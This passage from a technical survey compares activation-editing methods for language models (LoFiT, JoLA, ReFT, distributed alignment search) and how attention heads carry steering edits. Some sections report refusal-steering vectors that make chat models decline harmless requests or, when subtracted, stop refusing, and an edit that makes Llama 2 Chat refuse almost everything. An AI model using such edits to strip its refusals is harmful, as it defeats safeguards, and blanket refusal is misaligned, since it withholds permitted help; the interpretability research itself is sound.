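Here $z_{\ell i}$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ before it is multiplied by the output matrix $W_O$, $\sigma_{\ell i}$ is the standard deviation of that output along $\theta_{\ell i}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A search over settings selected 48 of the model's 1,024 heads and a strength of 15.

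A probe finds heads whose output predicts whether an answer is true. Unlike the indirect effect used for function vectors, it doesn't test whether those heads influence the answer. Li and colleagues tested the choice of direction, using a score that multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones. The unedited model got 30.5 per cent, random directions 31.2 and the difference of means 42.3. Editing every head gave 35.4. They did not try random heads. Wang and Veitch later searched for the best edit to one head at a time, and 5 of 24 random heads worked as well as larger edits, although none of the 5 had an accurate probe. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which may predict truth more accurately but still doesn't test whether the heads influence the answer.

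### How LoFiT selects heads and trains offsets

*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) replaces both the probe and the difference of means with training. The method has two stages, and the model's weights stay frozen throughout.

The first stage gives every head a vector of scaling factors $A_{\ell i}$, with one number for each dimension of the head's output:

$$z_{\ell i} \;\to\; (1 + A_{\ell i}) \odot z_{\ell i}$$

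The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The factors start close to zero, so at first the model behaves almost as before. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, plus a penalty on the size of the factors:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \lVert A_{\ell i} \rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes the scaling factors towards zero unless they help. Yin and colleagues then rank the heads by the norm of $A_{\ell i}$, keep the top 3 or 10 per cent, and discard the factors.

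In the second stage they train one offset $v_{\ell i}$ for each selected head, on the same examples and with plain cross-entropy:

$$z_{\ell i} \;\to\; z_{\ell i} + v_{\ell i}$$

For TruthfulQA they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, because Li and colleagues had found ordinary supervised training ineffective there. DPO takes a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful one $y^-$ to the same question, and minimises

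$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the edited model's probability, $\pi_0$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ was 0.5. The loss falls as the edited model shifts probability from the untruthful answer to the truthful one.

The final edit has few trained numbers. In Llama 2 7B, editing 3 per cent of the heads takes 128 numbers for each of 32 heads, or 4,096 in total. The 10 per cent version edits 96 heads and has 12,288 numbers.

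An offset doesn't depend on anything its head computes. The offsets in layer $\ell$ together add

$$\sum_i W_O^{\ell i}\, v_{\ell i}$$

to the residual stream, and this vector is the same for every token and every prompt. Li and colleagues had pointed out that their own edit likewise amounts to one constant vector per layer, however many heads it covers. The choice of heads matters to the second stage only because each head's output matrix reaches a different subspace. A head could therefore be a good place for an offset because its output matrix happens to reach useful directions, even if the head normally does nothing for the task. The first stage is less exposed to this problem, since scaling acts on what the head actually outputs.

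### Chosen heads against random heads

Yin and colleagues tested the selection step by training offsets on sets of heads chosen in other ways. Each set contained about 3 per cent of the heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B. The tasks were TruthfulQA; CLUTRR, in which the model infers a family relationship from a short story; and MQuAKE, in which it answers a question as if a fact the answer depends on were different. Each task had between 134 and 326 training examples.

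The alternatives were random heads, the heads with the most accurate probes, all the heads in the layer with the most accurate probe, and the heads with the largest offsets after offsets were trained on every head. The accuracies in the table are averages over the three models.

| Heads edited | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 22.5% | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| Best probes, computed shifts (Inference-Time Intervention) | 31.9% | 41.4% | 69.4% | 47.6% |
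| One whole layer, trained offsets | 43.6% | 72.7% | 85.2% | 67.2% |
| Random, trained offsets | 52.0% | 68.1% | 88.2% | 69.4% |
| Largest offsets, retrained | 49.7% | 71.4% | 88.6% | 69.9% |
| Best probes, trained offsets | 56.8% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| LoFiT's selection, trained offsets | 58.4% | 73.0% | 88.7% | 73.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from training the offsets. Replacing computed shifts with trained offsets raises the mean by 24 points when probes choose the heads. Switching to the heads LoFiT selects adds another 1.5 points.

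Training offsets on random heads achieves about 89 per cent of LoFiT's gain over the unedited models. The figure is 98 per cent on CLUTRR, 90 on MQuAKE and 78 on TruthfulQA, so the evidence that the choice of heads matters comes mainly from TruthfulQA. On that benchmark, LoFiT's heads beat random ones by 11.5 points in Llama 2 7B but by only 2.4 in Llama 2 13B. Yin and colleagues give one figure for random heads in each case, without the spread between random draws, so it is hard to tell how unusual a gap of two or three points would be.

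The LoFiT paper also tested drawing the same number of random heads from every layer, and drawing more from the layers that seemed important. Both did worse than uniform sampling, which suggests that LoFiT's advantage does not come only from finding the right layers.

### Heads chosen for another task

Comparing the selected heads with a random set tests whether selection helps, but the selected heads might help with any task. Yin and colleagues therefore selected heads using one task and trained offsets on them for another.

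For TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads chosen for the task itself did significantly better than heads chosen for another task in all three models. The gap reached about 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, and in Llama 2 13B the other task's heads did worse than random ones. For CLUTRR, heads chosen for any task worked about equally well. Yin and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR is easy enough for the models to learn without task-specific heads.

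The selected heads also differ by task. Two runs on the same task with different random seeds selected roughly the same heads, while sets for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads, which is still more than chance would produce. The function vector method, by contrast, uses one set of heads for all tasks.

The result for borrowed heads is the study's strongest evidence that location depends on the task, but these heads might do badly partly because they are concentrated in the wrong layers. LoFiT's heads for a given task cluster in neighbouring layers, whereas random heads are spread over the whole model. Putting all the offsets in one layer of Llama 2 13B raised its TruthfulQA score only from 29.1 to 31.5 per cent. A control with random heads from the same layers as the borrowed heads would help to test this explanation.

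On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, accuracy rose with the number of heads edited until it levelled off at 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the number of trained parameters, since a smaller edit is less expressive. They compared chosen and random heads at 3 per cent, where a good choice presumably matters most. Random heads might perform as well as chosen ones if more heads were edited.

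These experiments show that offsets on the selected heads are sufficient to produce the behaviour and work somewhat better than offsets elsewhere. They don't show that the heads are necessary, because none of them removes the heads to see whether the behaviour fails. They also don't show that ordinary fine-tuning would change these heads.

Some of the offsets also seem to work differently from a function vector. Yin and colleagues applied the logit lens to the offsets trained on CLUTRR in Llama 2 7B and found words such as "father", "brother" and "cousin" among the top tokens. Two of their four examples come from the last two of the model's 32 layers. Function vectors have almost no effect that late. An offset there probably acts more directly, by making family words more likely regardless of the question.

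### JoLA learns the heads and the edit together

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) object in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* that LoFiT requires the number of heads to be set by hand and cannot change which heads it has selected once the second stage begins. LoFiT also selects heads by how useful it is to scale them but then trains offsets on them, and a head that is useful to scale may not be useful to offset.

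Their method, JoLA, trains everything at once. Every head gets a scaling vector $m$, an offset $a$, and a gate for each:

$$z \;\to\; (1 + g_m\, m) \odot z + g_a\, a$$

When both gates are 0 the head is unchanged. A gate of exactly 0 or 1 is hard to train by gradient descent, because a small change to the parameters has no effect on it. JoLA therefore draws each gate at random from a Hard-Concrete distribution, which has some probability of giving exactly 0, some of giving exactly 1, and otherwise gives a value in between. Training adjusts a parameter $\phi$ that controls these probabilities. There is a formula for the probability that a gate is not 0, so the loss can penalise the expected number of open gates:

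$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} \left[\, P(g_m \neq 0) + P(g_a \neq 0) \,\right]$$

The gates start open, and many close during training. Afterwards each gate takes its expected value, and the researcher can drop edits whose gates are close to zero. The researcher no longer chooses the number of heads, though $\lambda$ still influences it.

Lai and colleagues trained JoLA on 200 examples per task and found that performance fell when they removed the gates or made the scaling vector and the offset share one. Offsets helped more than scaling. JoLA's gates also worked better than three head-selection methods borrowed from pruning, the practice of deleting unneeded parts of a network. These ablations show that being selective helps, but they are weaker evidence about location than LoFiT's because they do not compare the learned heads with an equal number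 of random ones.

JoLA outscored LoFiT in these experiments, but the comparison may be unfair to LoFiT. Lai and colleagues averaged each rival method's scores over five hyperparameter settings instead of using its best setting. They list learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005 for LoFiT, whereas Yin and colleagues had trained offsets at rates of 0.005 and above.

### Fixed vectors with a trained selection

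No direct replication of LoFiT's head-selection experiment seems to have appeared, but later work has tested the same idea in other ways. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, trained only the selection. They took each head's mean output $t$ over 50 prompts with ten examples each, much as for a function vector. They then trained one number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 per head, which mixes this mean into the head's output at the last token of a prompt without examples:

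$$z \;\to\; (1 - \alpha)\, z + \alpha\, t$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, this means training 1,024 values of $\alpha$, most of which ended up near 0 or 1. Park and colleagues tested the heads on the 57 tasks from the original function vector study. Inserting the mean outputs of heads with $\alpha$ above 0.5 raised average accuracy from 9.9 to 88.9 per cent, while inserting those of the remaining heads lowered it to 3.7 per cent.

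They then kept a task's mean outputs but used the head selection learned for a different task. When the model had to pick out the one adjective among four verbs, the task's own selection scored 94.3 per cent, and the selection for picking out a verb among four adjectives scored 4.8. English-to-French translation scored 81.2 per cent with its own selection, 80.7 with the one for translating into German, and 34.0 with the one for naming a musician's instrument. These gaps are much larger than LoFiT's. One likely reason is that the vectors are fixed, so training cannot adapt them to a poor choice of heads as it can adapt offsets.

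However, the selections contain about half of all the heads, so this is hardly evidence that a few heads carry a task. Half may well be more than necessary, since the training has no penalty on the number of heads. Such a large selection is also a flexible edit itself, because the choice of which 500 or so heads to switch on can encode a good deal about a task. The best combination may depend on how the heads' outputs add up or cancel. Still, similar tasks can use each other's selections, which suggests that the selections are not arbitrary.

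Selecting heads without training leads to a similar ambiguity. In Gemma 2 2B, Adler and colleagues found that ranking by indirect effect selected heads in layers 12 to 15, while their mean-field method favoured heads in layers 6 to 9, and neither set was consistently better.

Work on models that process images also gives mixed results, although it trains weights rather than offsets. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning two chosen heads out of 16 in each layer improved the target task more than fine-tuning two random heads or all 16. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), a study of models that control robots, found that the selected heads overlapped by 5 to 74 per cent between tasks. But in a test that classified inputs by a vote among 20 heads, random heads were right 82.5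 per cent of the time, which the paper calls surprisingly competitive. That test only reads information from the heads, as a probe does, and suggests that much of the information is available in many heads.

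## ReFT: the view that a behaviour is a low-rank edit of the hidden state

LoFiT and JoLA train their edits but still treat the attention head as the unit to edit. Representation fine-tuning (*ReFT*; Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) edits the hidden state itself, regardless of which components contributed to it. The method assumes that changing a behaviour requires moving the hidden state along only a few directions.

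### From testing for a concept to training an edit

Many earlier interpretability studies had changed how a model handled a concept, such as grammatical gender or number, by altering its hidden states only within a linear subspace, the space spanned by a small set of directions. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if concepts occupy subspaces, editing a subspace might control behaviour better than editing weights, and with far fewer trained parameters. Their main version, LoReFT, trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. In one demonstration, they trained 32,772 parameters on five examples, in under 30 seconds, to make Llama 2 Chat imitate a chatbot that refuses almost every question.

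This saving applies to training and storage. A developer can merge LoRA's matrices into the model's weights, so they add no computation when the model runs, but a ReFT edit remains an extra step whenever the model processes a prompt.

Evidence that a subspace encodes a single concept, such as grammatical gender, doesn't imply that a few directions are enough for solving a word problem, which involves many concepts and several steps. Wu and colleagues treat the idea as a hypothesis and judge it mainly by how well the edits work.

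Their formula comes from a way of testing whether a subspace encodes a concept. An interchange intervention is another name for activation patching, from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Geiger and colleagues introduced a distributed version in 2023, which swaps only the part of the hidden state that lies in a chosen subspace:

$$h_b \;\to\; h_b + R^\top (R h_s - R h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ is the base hidden state, $h_s$ is the source hidden state, and $R$ is an $r \times d$ matrix with orthonormal rows. $Rh$ therefore gives the $r$ coordinates of $h$ in the subspace spanned by those rows, and $R^\top$ maps coordinates back to a $d$-dimensional vector.

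The researcher specifies what the model should output if the swap transfers the concept, and distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for the $R$ that makes this output most probable. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". If a subspace encodes the order of the two names, replacing its contents with those from a sentence that begins "John and Mary" should make the model predict "John".

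### LoReFT, term by term

DAS needs a source input for which the hidden state already has the desired value. In fine-tuning there is usually no such input, because the aim is a behaviour that the base model doesn't show. LoReFT therefore replaces the source coordinates $Rh_s$ with a trained function of the current hidden state, $Wh + b$:

$$h \;\to\; h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$ and $W$ are both $r \times d$ matrices and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers. Training adjusts all three to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the task, while the model's weights stay frozen. The edit works as follows:

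1. $Rh$ reads the current coordinates of $h$ in the subspace.
2. $Wh + b$ computes new coordinates.
3. Subtracting the first from the second gives the distance to move along each direction.
4. $R^\top$ converts these distances into a vector of $d$ numbers, which the edit adds to $h$.

After the edit, the coordinates in the subspace are $Wh + b$. Multiplying the edited hidden state by $R$ gives $Rh + (Wh + b - Rh) = Wh + b$, because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix. The components of $h$ perpendicular to the rows of $R$ do not change.

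A rank-1 edit in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let $R = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, $W = (1,\ -1)$ and $b = 2$.

- For $h = (2,\ 1)$, the current coordinate is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ and the new one is $2 - 1 + 2 = 3$. The edit moves $h$ by $+1$ along $R$, to $(2.6,\ 1.8)$.
- For $h = (1,\ 3)$, the current coordinate is $3$ and the new one is $1 - 3 + 2 = 0$. The edit moves $h$ by $-3$ along $R$, to $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$.

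The same edit moves the two inputs in opposite directions, which adding a fixed vector could not do. The edit leaves their coordinates along the perpendicular direction $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ unchanged, at $1$ for the first input and $-1$ for the second.

In this example $W$ is not parallel to $R$, so the new coordinate depends partly on a component of $h$ that the edit never changes. The low rank limits where the edit can write and how many numbers it can compute from $h$, namely $r$, but those numbers can depend on any direction of $h$. The claim that a behaviour occupies a small subspace therefore applies to what the edit writes, not to the information it uses.

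The most direct evidence for that claim is a small experiment on combining subspaces. Wu and colleagues trained a rank-8 edit on LLaMA 7B, using four directions for continuing English text in German and the other four for following instructions. When they asked in English how to reduce air pollution, the German half alone produced one short German phrase, and the instruction half alone produced a list in English. Together they produced a list of suggestions in German, although no training example had combined the two skills. The result is encouraging, but the only evidence for it is a couple of printed examples without scores.

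### Fixed vectors and DiReFT

If $W = R$, the terms $Wh$ and $Rh$ cancel and the edit becomes

$$h \;\to\; h + R^\top b$$

When $W = R$, the edit adds the same steering vector, $R^\top b$, to every hidden state. For instance, $W = R = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $b = 2$ give $(1.2,\ 1.6)$. The rank no longer matters, because $R^\top b$ is a single vector however many rows $R$ has. A function vector has this form, and so do LoFiT's offsets once they are summed within a layer.

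Setting $W = 0$ gives an intermediate case, $h + R^\top(b - Rh)$. It overwrites whatever the subspace contained by moving every input to the same coordinates $b$, so how far an input moves depends on where it starts.

DiReFT is a simpler version that Wu and colleagues introduced to cut training time:

$$h \;\to\; h + W_2^\top (W_1 h + b)$$

DiReFT, a variant of LoReFT, does not require the rows of the projection matrix to be perpendicular and of length one, and it does not subtract the hidden state's current coordinates. Wu and colleagues compare it to LoRA applied directly to hidden states.

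DiReFT and LoReFT can represent exactly the same edits. LoReFT's change to the hidden state is $R^\top((W - R)h + b)$. Training can give $W$ any value, so $W - R$ can also take any value, and subtracting $R$ does not restrict the possible edits. Similarly, any $W_2^\top$ equals $R^\top M$ for some $R$ with perpendicular rows of length one and some $r \times r$ matrix $M$, which can be multiplied into $W$ and $b$. If the two methods score differently, the difference must come from how they train or the settings they use.

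Wu and colleagues compared six versions of the formula on four sets of arithmetic word problems. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| $h + R^\top b$ (fixed vector) | 31.3% | 39.5% |
| $h + R^\top(b - Rh)$ (fixed destination) | 37.1% | 47.4% |
| $h + R^\top(Wh + b)$ | 42.9% | 49.3% |
| $h + W_2^\top(W_1 h + b - W_2 h)$ | 42.4% | 49.0% |
| DiReFT | 40.6% | 48.0% |
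| LoReFT | 42.6% | 49.6% |

The last four rows can all represent the same edits, and their scores differ by at most 2.3 points. The fixed vector scores 10 to 11 points below LoReFT, so letting the edit depend on the hidden state clearly helps on these problems. However, simple overwriting, which moves every input to the same coordinates, closes about half of that gap in the 7B model and nearly four-fifths in the 13B model.

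The comparison probably overstates LoReFT's advantage slightly. The first two edits have half as many trained parameters as LoReFT, and every version except DiReFT used settings chosen for LoReFT. Arithmetic is also where LoReFT does worst relative to LoRA, and a fixed vector might fall less far behind on easier tasks.

### Layers, positions and rank come from a search

Wu and colleagues define an intervention as a triple $\langle \Phi, P, l \rangle$, where $\Phi$ is the function that edits the hidden state, $P$ is a set of token positions and $l$ is a layer. A ReFT method is any set of non-overlapping interventions. The argument from linear subspaces concerns only $\Phi$. The researcher chooses $P$, $l$ and the rank $r$ by testing options on held-out data, so ReFT assumes the form of the edit but leaves its location mostly open.

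The search is also fairly coarse. For arithmetic in LLaMA 7B, Wu and colleagues tried three hand-picked sets of eight layers and all 32 layers together. They edited between one and 11 tokens at each end of the prompt, with ranks from 8 to 64. LoReFT did best with every layer edited, while DiReFT did best with eight layers between 4 and 22. The two formulas can represent the same edits, so this difference suggests that the search finds settings that train well, which need not match where the model does arithmetic.

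The best settings were different for other tasks. For following instructions, the best edit had rank 4 and covered layers 3, 9, 18 and 24, at the first five and last five prompt tokens. For all eight language-understanding tasks in the smaller RoBERTa models, a rank-1 edit in every layer worked best, and only the number of edited tokens varied.

Wu and colleagues chose LoReFT's settings for arithmetic using grade-school maths questions, then reused them, with shorter training, for questions about everyday physical and social situations. LoReFT still outscored LoRA on the second set of questions. The same sites can therefore work for two rather different abilities, although the best sites for each have little room to differ when every layer is edited.

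Unlike the formula, the layers, positions and rank have no table of scored ablations. Wu and colleagues give their experience as advice:

- Editing one token position always worked less well than editing several, but editing too many can slow training and lower performance.
- Editing all layers is a good starting point, and users can then remove layers to save parameters.
- A higher rank does not reliably help, and 4 is a reasonable first choice.
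- Using the same trained matrices at the start and end of the prompt halves the number of parameters and sometimes improves results.

The advice on rank fits the idea that a few directions are enough, though Wu and colleagues suspect that higher ranks simply train more slowly. None of the advice comes with a matched random control, so it is hard to tell how much worse an arbitrary choice of layers would be.

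Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, measured the effect of position. They trained fixed steering vectors rather than LoReFT edits but, like ReFT, added them to only a few prompt tokens. Each vector was trained to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on concept use, relevance and fluency, and the overall score combines the three grades.

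| Tokens edited | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including generated ones | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First 4 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

Editing the whole prompt put the concept into the answers most strongly but damaged them in other ways. Editing two tokens at each end of the prompt scored best in all three models. The lead over four at each end is small, and each score is the best from a search over settings on only ten concepts per model. The prompts were also short, averaging between 13 and 21 tokens. On maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token edit did worse than editing every token in both Gemma models, but better in Qwen.

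The principled training in the paper's subtitle concerns the size of the edit. Bao and colleagues write the vector as a strength multiplied by a direction and use scaling theory to derive how the learning rates and starting values of the two should change with the model's width. They chose the positions by trying them out and leave more general methods to future work. They fixed the layer in advance, reasoning that steering vectors usually work best in the middle of a model.

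They also found that a vector trained to edit every token does not transfer directly to editing a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two cases differ. An edit to the prompt acts mainly through the keys and values that later tokens read from the edited positions, whereas an edit to every token also acts directly on the generated tokens. The best direction therefore depends on where the edit is applied as well as on the concept, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only finds the direction in which the model already stores the concept.

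### Whether training creates a new route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a more serious problem. They showed that a subspace found by DAS can produce the right output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with an input $x$, three hidden units and an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

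The output always equals the input, and $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two hidden states differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$. The patch adds half of this difference to each unit, so the hidden state changes from $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$ to $(3,\ 2,\ 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as patching $h_3$ would give. The patch succeeds even though the direction it uses plays no part in the network's normal computation.

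Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write the order of the names into the residual stream, and heads from layer 9 onwards read it. The layer-8 MLP lies between them and contributes very little. The researchers used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A score of 0 means no change, and a score above 100 per cent means the preference reverses on average.

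| Patch | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP does not help at all. In the residual stream, the three patches roughly agree. Every direction there is connected to at least one later component, so for this column the researchers removed the part that three of the name-reading heads ignore when forming their queries.

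Testing on new examples doesn't reveal the problem. Makelov and colleagues scored the directions on sentences whose names, objects and templates weren't used in training, and the MLP direction still worked. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is the strongest evidence that the effect is an illusion, because that direction can't reflect anything the MLP had learned.

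The interpretation is still in dispute. Several of the researchers behind ReFT and DAS published a reply to Makelov and colleagues in 2024, and *ReFT* cites it to support the claim that DAS can localise concepts. One objection that Makelov and colleagues discuss is that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. If one rotates the hidden layer of the small network, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, and they argue that components do different enough jobs to be kept separate.

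The other objection is that the MLP might really contain two subspaces that encode the order of the names and cancel each other out. Patching the whole layer would then have no effect, while patching one subspace would have a real one. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they expect to find a direction that has an effect when patched in almost any MLP that lies between two communicating components. It would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

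They still recommend using DAS, but in the residual stream, which every update at a token position has to pass through, and with other experiments to check the result. LoReFT also edits the residual stream, but it computes the new coordinates itself, whereas DAS takes them from a real run of the model. LoReFT can therefore produce values that never normally occur, so working in the residual stream may not make it safe. In the small network, LoReFT would not need the disconnected unit. With $R = (0,\ 1,\ 0)$, $W = (0,\ 0,\ -0.5)$ and $b = 2.5$, it sets $h_2$, a unit that the network never uses, to $2.5 - 0.5x$, and the output becomes 5 for every input, as intended.

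Wu and colleagues accept that ReFT may work by creating new causal pathways or by changing the strength of existing ones. Their memorisation tests suggest that it can create new ones. They trained a rank-1 edit at a single layer, on the last token of a prompt that was just a short code. With 4,097 trained numbers, LLaMA 7B reproduced the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without error. The model had probably seen the book in training, and it did much worse when the words were scrambled, so the edit presumably relied on text the model already knew. But similar edits also made the model reproduce sequences of up to 128 random tokens. The model can't have had a route from the code to a random sequence, so training the edit must have created one. The *Alice* edit also worked at most layers, so its success at any one layer is very weak evidence of where the model stores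 the book.

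## Value-output writes: the view that behaviour changes in what attention writes

The value-output view holds that when behaviour changes, attention heads write different content but still attend to nearly the same tokens. Unlike ReFT, it makes a claim about particular components. If it is right, anyone trying to locate a change in behaviour can ignore the query and key matrices.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that add a vector to the hidden state and trace its effects through later layers. These experiments test how an edit takes effect, but they are only indirect evidence about what fine-tuning does.

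### Splitting the change in a head's output

Suppose an edit changes the hidden states from $h_j$ to $h'_j$ and a head's attention weights from $a_{ij}$ to $a'_{ij}$. The change in what the head writes at position $i$ is then

$$\Delta\text{write}_i = \underbrace{\sum_j a'_{ij}\, W_{OV}\,(h'_j - h_j)}_{\text{value part}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\, W_{OV}\, h_j}_{\text{attention part}}$$

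The change in what attention writes has a value part, which comes from reading different content, and an attention part, which comes from reading the old content in different proportions. On the value-output view, the attention part should be small, or at least behaviour should hardly depend on it.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this split in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. The split is exact but not unique. The value part above uses the new attention weights, so it includes the joint effect of changing both weights and hidden states. Using the old weights in the value part and the new hidden states in the attention part would move that joint effect to the attention part and leave the total unchanged. The two versions nearly agree when attention barely changes, but when it changes a lot, the share of the change due to values depends on which version is used.

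Fine-tuning can also change the OV matrix. The value part then contains $W'_{OV}h'_j - W_{OV}h_j$, which can be large even if the head's inputs are unchanged.

### A vector at every token, or only at the last

Take a head at the second of two tokens, with attention weights of 0.7 on the first token and 0.3 on the second. Let $W_{OV}h_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $W_{OV}h_2 = (0,\ 1)$, so the head writes $(0.7,\ 0.3)$. Now add a steering vector $s$ to both hidden states, and let $W_{OV}s = (2,\ 1)$. Ignoring normalisation, the head writes

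$$0.7\,(3,\ 1) + 0.3\,(2,\ 2) = (2.7,\ 1.3)$$

This is the old output plus $(2,\ 1)$. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the output would go from $(0.2,\ 0.8)$ to $(2.2,\ 1.8)$, which is the same shift. Attention weights sum to one, so a vector $s$ added at every position always contributes $W_{OV}s$ to the value part.

The attention part can be nonzero. If adding $s$ also moved the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, the head would write $(2.5,\ 1.5)$. The total change would then be $(1.8,\ 1.2)$, the sum of $(2,\ 1)$ from the values and $(-0.2,\ 0.2)$ from the attention.

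There is some reason to expect the attention part to be small in this setting. Before the softmax, and up to a constant, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(h_i + s)^\top W_{QK}(h_j + s) = h_i^\top W_{QK}h_j + h_i^\top W_{QK}s + s^\top W_{QK}h_j + s^\top W_{QK}s$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, and a softmax ignores anything added equally to all its inputs. Only the third term can redirect attention. The cancellation is not exact in practice, because normalisation scales each token differently and many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position. Still, adding the same vector everywhere is an edit that is partly biased towards the value route from the start.

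With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, adding $s$ only at the last token makes the value part $0.3 \times (2,\ 1) = (0.6,\ 0.3)$. A head that gives that token a weight of only 0.01 would pass on almost none of the vector. The attention weights therefore determine how much of the edit each head passes on, even if the edit does not change them.

Normalisation complicates the first case slightly. The models in these studies divide each hidden state by its root mean square before attention and multiply it by learned weights $\gamma$, one for each dimension. The contribution of $s$ to the value part becomes

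$$\Big(\sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{r_j}\Big)\, W_{OV}(\gamma \odot s)$$

where $r_j$ is the root mean square of $h_j + s$. The direction is still the same for every token and every prompt, but the size now depends on the input and on the attention weights. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, derive this result and call $W_{OV}(\gamma \odot s)$ the steering value vector of the head.

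### Freezing attention during refusal steering

Cheng and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the value-output view. They tested a steering vector for refusal on chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding the vector at every token makes the model decline harmless requests, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

To freeze attention, they ran the model twice for each new token. They first ran it without the vector and recorded the attention weights in every layer. They then ran it with the vector, but replaced its attention weights with the recorded ones. They froze the values in the same way, by reusing the value vectors from the unsteered run.

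Two narrower tests removed only the vector's direct effect, one by subtracting the vector from the inputs of the value matrices and the other by subtracting it from the inputs of the MLPs. Changes that earlier layers had made in response to the vector stayed in place.

The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused. The last column gives the loss of steering performance, averaged over the three models and both steering directions.

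| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary steering) | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Attention weights frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83% |
| Values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.00% |
| Direct effect on values removed | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.00% |
| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17% |

The gap between 8.83 and 64 per cent is large and has the same sign in every model and in both directions of steering. Individual losses from freezing attention range from 3 to 15 per cent. For this behaviour, most of the effect clearly does not require attention weights to change.

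Freezing the attention weights removes the vector's direct effect on attention, but keeps any effect it has through the generated text. At each step, the unsteered run that supplies the weights receives the text the steered model has generated so far. Once the answer begins with an apology, the recorded weights reflect that apology. The first few tokens of a refusal probably matter a great deal, so the 8.83 per cent may understate the overall role of attention.

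Freezing the values also blocks the vector's indirect effects. If the vector changes an MLP's output at an earlier token, that change can reach later tokens only through the values. Removing only the vector's direct effect on the values still causes a 47 per cent loss, nearly three-quarters of the loss from freezing them completely. Much of the effect on the values therefore comes from the vector itself, which each head transforms through its own OV matrix.

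### What the steering value vectors contain

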